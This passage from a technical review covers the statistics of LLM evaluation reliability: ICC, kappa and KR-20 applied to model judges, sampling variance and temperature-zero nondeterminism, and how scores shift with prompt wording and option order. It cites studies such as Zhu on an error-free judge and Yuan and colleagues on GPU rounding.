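This ICC is the dependability index for a single session. Its denominator includes the variance between sessions, so a general rise in scores from one session to the next lowers the coefficient. Other versions of the ICC leave out that variance and measure only consistency.

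Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores from two occasions, and parallel-forms reliability is the correlation between scores on two versions of a test that are meant to be equivalent. The two coefficients differ in the example model from the previous section. If the evaluator reruns identical prompts, the two sets of confidence scores should correlate at (0.050 + 0.020 + 0.010) / 0.120 = 0.67. The correlation falls to 0.50 if the wording changes but the option order stays the same, and to 0.42 if both change.

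### Constant answers and range restriction

Suppose a model gives 90 percent confidence on every question, under every wording and in every sample. Its raw agreement with itself is 100 percent. But its confidence doesn't vary between questions either, so the ICC is 0/0, which is undefined. Kappa is also undefined, because the agreement expected by chance is 100 percent.

A little noise makes the coefficients computable but not more informative. If the model reports 85 percent confidence instead of 90 percent on a random tenth of its answers in each run, two runs match on about 82 percent of questions and kappa is about zero. Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that one should expect a coefficient of zero when raters cannot distinguish among the things they rate. The model's confidence never moves by more than five points, but it is useless for deciding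 which questions to check.

Uniform answers are not always a fault. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that raters may put most cases in one class because most cases belong there, and that being right about this does not raise their kappa. Similarly, a model that reports 90 percent confidence on every question is well calibrated if it answers 90 percent of them correctly.

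In less extreme cases, known as range restriction, the objects become more alike and the coefficient falls even if the error stays the same. If the evaluator of the example model keeps only hard questions and the variance between questions drops from 0.050 to 0.010, the coefficient for one call falls from 0.42 to 0.010 / 0.080 = 0.13. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one score, is 26 percentage points in both cases.

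### An error-free judge with a reliability of 0.52

Zhu (2026) shows the problem with real data in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer included a random selection of them. Zhu often replaced a missing fact with a sentence on the same subtopic that did not state it. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict for every fact without human graders.

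Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each fact was present. For 180 of the answers, it returned ten usable verdicts each. Of these verdicts, 4.72 percent were wrong, nearly all because the model accepted missing facts. It accepted 10.4 percent of missing facts and rejected 0.1 percent of those present.

KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. Reading 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore mean giving a judge that never errs the same mediocre rating. KR-20 splits the variance into parts for answers, checklist items and a remainder, so it has no separate term for a judge that scores everything. If the judge is too generous to one answer, for example, that answer looks better.

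The two coefficients were nearly equal partly by coincidence. When Zhu added errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's error rates, but made each error independent of the others, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The judge's real errors clustered within answers and questions, which made its verdicts more consistent and brought the coefficient back up to 0.522. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two coefficients ran from −0.073 to 0.074.

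Zhu then simulated sets of answers that differed in how much their quality varied, while keeping the judge's error rate at 4.72 percent. KR-20 was 0.01 when all answers had the same expected number of facts and 0.68 when that number varied most. KR-20 was also nearly the same for a judge with a 10 percent error rate (0.451) and a judge with a 20 percent error rate who graded a more varied set (0.457), so the coefficients didn't show that one judge made errors twice as often.

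Two other statistics failed the same check. A form of the dependability index for pass-or-fail decisions, based on squared distances from the pass mark, gave the error-free verdicts between 0.54 and 0.68, depending on the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which treats the ten facts as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often decisions based on the sample would match those based on the whole pool, gave them between 0.75 and 0.85. The real judge's pass-or-fail decisions were correct 90 to 96 percent of the time.

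The study used only one judge, and the task was easier than most grading because checklist sentences appeared word for word in the answers. Counting all the unusable verdicts as errors would raise the error rate to 18.3 percent. However, the central point follows from the formula and doesn't depend on this judge.

Rerunning the judge would not have solved the problem. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, two runs gave identical scores, so the test-retest coefficient was 1.000. A bad judge that repeated its scores exactly would get the same coefficient as a good one. Zhu recommends comparing the verdicts with correct ones or varying the wording of the judge's instructions. Varying the wording can show how much it affects the verdicts even when the judge always gives the same response to the same prompt, although simulations with three wordings produced very imprecise estimates.

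Zhu could control how much the answers varied, but in self-assessments the spread of confidence scores comes partly from the model. If two models have equally noisy confidence on the same questions, the one that uses more of the scale will get the higher coefficient. Evaluators who compare models should therefore report the variance between questions and the error variance separately. They can also check confidence against an answer key, which serves the same purpose as Zhu's correct verdicts.

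### The reliability paradox

An effect can be easy to reproduce on average and still be a poor way to tell individuals apart. Hedge and colleagues had students complete seven well-known psychological tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word is the name of a different colour. This slowdown replicates almost every time, but its ICC was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. For the flanker task, in which people respond to an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows, the ICCs were 0.40 and 0.57. In a third task, people responded faster to a large letter than to the small letters that formed it, and this effect had an ICC of 0 even though it was robust.

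Hedge and colleagues trace the paradox to how much people differ from one another. When everyone shows an effect of about the same size, the average is precise and a statistical test easily detects the effect. But measurement error can then determine how people rank, so the ICC is low. Similarly, a new wording that lowers every model's confidence by about ten points would have a robust effect, but the size of each model's drop would not reliably show which models are most sensitive to wording.

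Many of these effects are differences between two scores, which lowers their reliability further. If both scores have the same variance and a reliability of ρ, and they correlate at r, the reliability of the difference is (ρ − r) / (1 − r). For example, if ρ is 0.80 and r is 0.70, the difference has a reliability of 0.33. In the flanker task, reaction times in the easy and hard conditions had ICCs of 0.74 and 0.66 in the first group, while the difference between them had an ICC of 0.40. An evaluator who subtracts a model's score under a neutral prompt from its score under pressure can expect a similar loss of reliability.

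Low reliability also weakens the observed correlation between measures. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between two measures of people's ability to withhold a response. Correcting for unreliability, by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raised it to 0.90, although the corrected figure is only an estimate. A weak correlation between a model's stated preferences and its behaviour could likewise reflect noisy measurement as well as a real gap between them.

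Better task design can improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that redesigned versions of some of these tasks measured individual differences reliably with fewer than 100 trials each.

### How reliably can researchers measure human metacognition?

In this research, metacognitive ability means how well a person's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. One common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) examined this and 16 other measures using existing experiments with two-choice tasks.

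The split-half correlation between scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials averaged 0.86 across the measures with 100 trials, but only 0.42 with 50. Scores were much less consistent across days in a dataset of 70 people tested on six days. The widely used M-Ratio, which adjusts for how well people perform the task, had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. The best measure, the difference between average confidence on correct and wrong answers, reached 0.75 with 400 trials. People's average confidence was far more stable, with a reliability above 0.86 at every sample size.

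People's overall level of confidence is therefore much more stable than how informative their confidence is. The test-retest results come from a single dataset, as Rahnev cautions, but they suggest that low reliability in models' self-assessments would not by itself distinguish models from people. The comparison is loose because a model with unchanged weights does not vary from day to day as a person does. Retesting a model with new wording or a new set of questions may be more useful than retesting it on another day.

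Rahnev also found that an earlier paper, *Measuring metacognitive performance*, mislabels a comparison of two halves of the same data as test-retest reliability. Because split-half and test-retest coefficients differ, readers need to check which facet a study varied as well as what it calls the result.

### Where 0.70 and 0.80 come from

Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.70 as the minimum and cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) shows that Nunnally considered 0.70 enough only in the early stages of research, when a rough measure saves time and effort. He recommended 0.80 for basic research and at least 0.90, preferably 0.95, for important decisions about individuals. Of 40 articles that cited Nunnally for the 0.70 rule, 26 did so for ordinary basic or applied research.

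Other conventions label the same numbers differently. Hedge and colleagues cite guidelines under which an ICC of 0.60 is "good" and 0.80 is "excellent", whereas Nunnally thought 0.80 was not nearly high enough for many practical uses.

A fixed threshold also gives researchers a reason to make their results reach it. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* analyzed three large collections of published alpha values and found more values at exactly 0.70 than legitimate practices could explain. AI evaluation researchers have used the same threshold. Zhu criticizes a 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues for treating any model that scores under 0.7 as unfit to judge, although the score also depends on how much the judged samples vary.

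Even when a threshold makes sense, a coefficient is only an estimate. In the newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a probability of about 1 percent that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about 95 percent that it was below 0.80.

An evaluator can set a more useful standard by deciding how much error is acceptable for the decision at hand. If a model's universe scores for confidence have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across questions, a generalizability coefficient of 0.70 means a typical relative error of about 15 points, and a coefficient of 0.90 means about 7 points. An error of 15 points may be acceptable for choosing which half of the answers to check first, but it is too large for accepting every answer with confidence above 80 percent.

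## Variation from sampling

In the example model from the earlier sections, random sampling alone typically changed the stated confidence by 20 percentage points between draws from the same prompt.

### How one token leads to another answer

Two runs of the same prompt start with identical probabilities. Once the software draws a different token in one run, the model computes the next probabilities from different text in each, and the outputs can differ more with each token.

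Suppose a model reasons before it answers a maths problem. In 55 percent of runs it starts by setting up an equation, which leads to the right answer 30 percent of the time. In the rest it starts by trying small cases, which works 90 percent of the time. Overall it is right in 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.90 = 57 percent of runs. A higher temperature would make the two openings more equally common, and a lower one would make the model start with the equation more often.

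*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that a few "forking tokens" determine how a text turns out. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues tested this in *Forking Fast* (2026) on 100 multiple-choice questions with two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 2025. They stopped a chain of reasoning at each token or sentence, generated 200 continuations from that point and counted the final answers. The distribution of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then changed sharply at a few points. Using only a few continuations per point produced apparent jumps everywhere, most of them due to sampling noise.

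Errors near the beginning of a model's reasoning are hard to undo. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two 2025 reasoning models a nearly complete solution as their first step and let them continue. In one version, they changed the solution's numerical result by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8 to 28.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 71.4 to 37.0 percent for Qwen3-8B. Because the errors were planted, these figures measure how strongly early text affects the answer, but not how often models make such errors on their own.

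### The arithmetic of repeated samples

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is p. The variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Two samples disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p).

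The average of n independent samples has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the average and p, is the square root of the variance, so halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

| p | Variance of one answer | Chance that two samples disagree | Standard error, 10 samples | Standard error, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% | 15.8 points | 5.0 points |
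| 0.70 | 0.21 | 42% | 14.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 18% | 9.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2% | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |

A short run of identical answers is weak evidence of stability. A model that answers a question correctly with probability 0.90 gives ten correct answers in a row about 35 percent of the time.

The formula 2p(1 − p) gives only the chance that one of two samples is right and the other wrong. Two wrong answers can also differ, so the chance that two samples give different answers is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. If a model gives the correct answer 50 percent of the time, one wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and another wrong answer 20 percent of the time, two samples will differ in correctness 50 percent of the time and in content 62 percent of the time.

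Stated confidence follows the same rule, with the variance of the confidence score in place of p(1 − p).

### What averaging leaves untouched

More samples give a better estimate of p, the probability that a single answer is correct, but do not change p. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 30 percent of the time, its average score approaches 30 percent as the number of samples grows. A majority vote of five samples lowers accuracy to 16 percent when p is 0.30 but raises it to 84 percent when p is 0.70.

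As the D study showed, averaging also leaves the effects of the wording and the option order in place. Nor does it correct a judge that misreads a certain kind of answer. The choice of questions adds further error when an evaluator generalizes about a model's ability beyond the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and an average of 1/6 from sampling, for a total of 1/4. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of the overall score is 5.0 points with one sample per question, 4.1 with two and 3.5 with four. Without more questions, it cannot fall below 2.9 points, however many samples the evaluator draws.

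### Why temperature zero hides the spread

At temperature 0, the model in the maths example would always begin with the equation, which is the more probable opening but fails 70 percent of the time. It would then follow a single path, probably to a wrong answer, even though it solves the problem in 57 percent of sampled runs. Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable answer.

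Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All*, measured how the chance of success depends on temperature. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four open models: two sizes of Qwen3, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B. For nearly all questions, the chance of success either started at 1 at temperature 0 and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a peak and then fell. For some questions in the second group, the peak came just above temperature 0, so a little randomness was enough to move the model away from a wrong answer it would otherwise have repeated every time.

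Temperature 0 thus rounds each question's probability of a correct answer to 0 or 1. In Miller's example, with true-or-false questions that take one token to answer, this raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of one sample per question at temperature 1, but repeated sampling can no longer reduce it. Rounding can also shift the average. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, accuracy rises from 67 to 75 percent without any change in the model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same trade-off in real comparisons of models on a coding benchmark. Most of the noise came from sampling at temperature 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, but the total was similar.

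A model that chooses one of two outcomes 51 percent of the time in a self-assessment is close to indifferent, but at temperature 0 it can appear to have an absolute preference. An evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves under its usual settings has to sample at those settings.

### Why temperature zero still gives different outputs

A model at temperature 0 often doesn't return the same text every time, although in principle it should. This happens because computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A language model performs enormous numbers of additions, and their order can depend on the type of processor (GPU),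 the number of GPUs and the batch size, which is how many requests the system handles together.

These tiny differences can change which token is selected when two are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 percent, so the model chose "have" and the text continued differently from there.

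Yuan and colleagues ran four models from 2024 and early 2025 at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They also compared number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems.

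| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME 2024 has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's outputs diverged on more than 90 percent of problems in BF16 and on 2.2 percent in FP32, yet its accuracy in BF16 varied by only about one point. Either many of the diverging outputs reached the same result, or gains and losses cancelled out.

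The researchers also tested random sampling and attribute much of the remaining variation between configurations to rounding, but their evidence for this is weaker. With 16 samples per AIME problem, the first model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32, but with 64 samples it varied more in FP32 than in BF16. If p is the model's probability of answering a problem correctly and p(1 − p) averages 0.10 over the 30 problems, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points with 16 samples.

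Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the unpredictable timing of a GPU's parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, quotes this explanation and calls it incomplete. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same GPU with the same data gives identical results. On a public server, however, the number of other people's requests varies, which changes the batch size and therefore the order in which the GPU adds numbers. A user can't see or control this, so the output appears random.

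To measure the effect, the lab generated 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a model from July 2025. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so counting different texts overstates how often the substance of an answer changes.

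After the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends the approach to produce identical results on different types of GPU. Such fixes let other researchers reproduce a result exactly, but the reproduced answer is still only one of those the model could have given. Messing notes that always taking the top token can lock a long chain of reasoning into early choices that do not represent the model's wider distribution of answers.

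### How much results change between runs

Agents, models that use tools over many steps, have more opportunities to diverge than models that answer a single question. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models from 2025 on the 500 software problems of SWE-Bench-Verified. They tested each model with two scaffolds and two temperatures and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

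Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation. With one scaffold, Qwen3-32B's scores at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. In one pair of runs, it wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run it looked in one file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and solved the problem. Temperature 0 also changed the performance being measured. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4 percent at temperature 1 to 20.4 percent at temperature 0.

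Results on individual tasks can change often between runs even when the overall score is fairly stable. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If tasks vary independently, that implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.11, where p is the probability of solving a given task. Two runs would then disagree on roughly 22 percent of tasks, even though their overall scores typically differ by about two points. Over five attempts, the agent solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once and 15.5 percent every time, so 37 percent had mixed results. For Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, the mixed share was 27 percent with the simpler scaffold.

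Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation they observed, detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that results differed most between runs on complex tasks that involve several applications. Low variation can also reflect consistently poor performance, as when one of ByteDance's Doubao models scored 0.10 out of 1 on an expense claim in all three runs.

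Longer reasoning may make errors less consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) drew at least 30 samples per question from models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. They divided each model's error into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varied between samples (variance). The share due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions. It was also higher for longer answers than for shorter answers to the same question, although accuracy was similar in both groups. On two of the benchmarks, however, the worked examples in the prompt also changed between samples, so those results do not isolate the effect of sampling.

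The share of error due to variance can also be misleading when accuracy differs. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and answers are scored right or wrong, the average squared error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the share is p. A model that improves from 50 to 90 percent correct becomes more consistent, because its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but the share rises from 50 to 90 percent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) disputes the related finding that larger models are often less coherent, and reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data.

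Graham and colleagues also ran a test with 175 questions chosen to be clear and to have either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and a judge model grouped the answers into positions that a speaker could not sincerely hold at the same time. Chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to the 2026 Claude Fable generation, took a single position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. The test deliberately flags only clear contradictions and leaves out ambiguous questions, so other questions may produce more variation.

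Some of the questions asked models to describe themselves. When asked "Who are you? Describe yourself." 20 times, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, gave compatible answers every time. A version of the same model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

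## Variation from prompt wording and option order

Since more samples from one prompt cannot reveal the effects of wording and option order, evaluators have to vary these directly.

### Formats, paraphrases and instructions

A formatting change keeps the words but alters the spacing, punctuation, capitalization or style of the option labels. A paraphrase rewords the question. An instruction change alters the request around the question, for example by giving the model a persona or asking for a number instead of a letter. Instruction changes are the hardest of the three to treat as cosmetic, because some, such as a request to reason first, change the task.

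Early research found very large effects from formatting alone. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt layouts, which might differ only in whether a space or a line break follows "Passage:". Across ten layouts on each of 53 classification tasks, the best and worst typically differed by 7.5 percentage points in accuracy. The largest gap, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. When one LLaMA-2 model beat another by at least two points, changing the layout reversed their order, again by at least two points, about 14 percent of the time.

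Whether layout or wording matters more depends on the task. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) tested eight small open models. On multiple-choice questions, all eight were more sensitive to a new template than to a paraphrase, while on open-ended requests, seven were more sensitive to the paraphrase.

### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Sclar and colleagues measure the performance spread, which is the highest accuracy under any prompt minus the lowest. This is easy to understand but grows with the number of prompts. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected spread is about 3.1 standard deviations for ten prompts and 5.0 for a hundred. The standard deviation therefore makes it easier to compare studies that use different numbers of prompts.

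Both of these measures use overall accuracy, so neither detects changes that cancel out. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer differs between prompts. It needs no answer key, and it counts changes from one wrong answer to another. It rises as the evaluator adds prompts, since each new prompt is another chance for the answer to change.

Chatterjee and colleagues' index, also called POSIX, can detect sensitivity even when the answer stays the same. For N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, with responses y₁ to y_N, it is

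ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ. Each term measures how much the probability of a response changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. Suppose a model answers "B" under two prompts, with a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.6 under the second. The index is then 0.41 (using natural logarithms), although the flip rate is zero. The drawbacks are that it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and that it can penalize harmless differences. If one template asks for "B" and another for "2", each response will be improbable under the other template even if the model always chooses the same option.

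Researchers use Spearman's rank correlation to compare the model rankings obtained with two prompts. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For K models, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Swapping two neighbouring models lowers it from 1 to 0.80 with four models, but only to 0.96 with seven. The correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so swapping neighbours that differ by a tenth of a point lowers it as much as swapping neighbours that differ by ten points.

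In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) adapt the reliability scores that social scientists use for people who label texts. Their intra-prompt score measures agreement between repeated runs of one prompt, and their inter-prompt score measures agreement across paraphrases. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. Barrie and colleagues suggest that high stability is some indication, though not a definitive one, that a measure is valid. As with Zhu's error-free and error-prone judges, agreement alone cannot show that the labels are right.

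### How much of the sensitivity is real?

A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because it does not recognize the answer's form. A prompt that makes such answers more common will appear to lower the model's ability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this causes much of the reported sensitivity.

They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they used 12 templates that differed in their instructions, answer format and way of requesting a response. They scored the open models' multiple-choice answers in two ways, first by comparing the probabilities of the options and then by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the written responses. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy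 ranged from 25 to 90 percent when scored by option probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and half a point when Gemini judged the responses.

The rankings of the models also became more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
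|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle two columns can be compared fairly because they cover the same models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a correlation of 0.50 still leaves considerable disagreement about which open model is best. The last column is higher partly because the commercial models are easy to tell apart from the open ones by accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the commercial models scored 94 to 96 percent and the open models 83 to 90 percent.

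On MATH, a set of competition problems, using a program to simplify mathematical expressions before comparing them gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as using a judge model. Without a safeguard like these, a single prompt that produces unreadable answers can dominate the results, as in Messing's MMLU study.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using changes that should leave the correct answer the same. For each model, they divided the variance of its right-or-wrong scores into two parts:

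Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions after averaging over the versions of each question. V_prompt is the average variance between versions of the same question. V_prompt made up about half of the total variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

One reason for the difference is that the two teams changed different things. Hua and colleagues rewrote templates, while Romanou and colleagues also deleted common words, split words, inserted strings of spaces, gave each word a 50 percent chance of a typo, and padded both ends of the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. At worst, changes to words and spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy by 6.5 points, but paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. The worst paraphrase also lowered the open models' accuracy by at most 1.2 points when the prompt contained no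 worked examples. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, was the exception, losing 5.7 points to paraphrases. Padding did the most damage to three of the six open models, and quotation marks alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set of changes would automatically raise the share of variance due to prompts.

Scoring probably explains another part of the variation. Romanou and colleagues told models to put their answers inside a special tag, and their program read only the tag. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent, well below the 20 to 25 percent expected from guessing among four or five options. Guessing alone would have produced a higher score, so many of Llama's answers were probably missing or unreadable. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, the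 researchers excluded answers they could not extract. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces then lowered accuracy by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning, compared with an average of 5.1 points for the same changes in the main results. The two figures weight the benchmarks differently, so failed extraction may not account for the whole gap.

Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once. V_prompt therefore includes any variation they would have seen from repeating the identical prompt, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

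The most important difference between the two studies is that Hua and colleagues' standard deviation describes changes in overall accuracy, while V_prompt describes changes on individual questions. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, correctness changed at least once on 14 percent of the questions, even though overall accuracy hardly moved. On GPQA Diamond, it changed on 48 percent. Treating the templates as raters, they calculated a kappa for each benchmark, ranging from 0.67 to 0.79. In Romanou and colleagues' terms, this means roughly 20 to 30 percent of the variance lay within questions. The samples are small, but the result is close to the figure for commercial models in *Brittlebench* and does not support Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact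 on correctness.

The share of variance due to prompts is also easy to misread when accuracy is high, because it can be large even when few answers change. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right under half of the prompts. Its accuracy is 70 percent, and prompts account for 0.05 of a total variance of 0.21, or 24 percent. A better model always gets 90 right and gets the other 10 right under half of the prompts. Its accuracy is 95 percent and it has half as many unstable questions, but prompts now account for 0.025 of 0.0475, or 53 percent.

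Together, the two studies suggest that poor scoring caused much of the extreme variation in accuracy. They also suggest that ordinary paraphrases have little effect on most models' average accuracy, although answers to individual questions still change. Larger models are often less sensitive to prompt wording, but not always. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that one measure of variation between prompts fell with size in the Llama family and rose with size in the Qwen family.

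### Position and label

Answers to multiple-choice questions can also change with the order of the options, even when the wording stays the same. The first option is usually labelled A, so a model that chooses A too often might favour either the first position or the letter itself. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarizes several early studies of the problem. In one, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering options changed performance by 13 to 75 percent. In another, Zheng and colleagues identified the letters as a main cause. In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues showed that reordering options could change the ranking of models on a benchmark.

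*PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered 50 four-option questions about scientific papers with 8 As, 8 Bs, 12 Cs and 22 Ds. Its accuracy of 84 percent did not reveal this uneven distribution. The developers then moved the option texts between the slots. This can show whether the system favours the last slot regardless of content, but not whether it favours the position or the letter, because the last slot is still labelled D.

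To separate the two explanations, an evaluator has to change the labels while keeping the texts in place, either by labeling them D, C, B and A or by replacing the letters with other symbols. A model that prefers a position will still choose the same slot, while one that prefers a letter will follow the letter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used different label scripts on legal questions and found that the models' preferences depended mainly on position and less on the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the same slot when the labels changed. However, the models saw only the options, without the question, so they had less information than in a normal test.

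### One question in four orders

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024. The question was which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the correct answer is heat. Park and Lee rotated the options so that each one appeared once in every position.

| Order (A, B, C, D) | Letter chosen | Content chosen | Probability of the chosen option | Probability of "heat" |
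|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat, light, solar, electrical | A | heat | not reported | same as chosen |
| electrical, heat, light, solar | A | electrical | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| solar, electrical, heat, light | A | solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| light, solar, electrical, heat | A | light | 0.68 | 0.32 |

A benchmark that used only the first order would mark the model correct. Across the four orders, the model is right once, as expected from guessing. But its probabilities show that it is not simply guessing, because heat was the only option that received much probability besides whichever was listed first.

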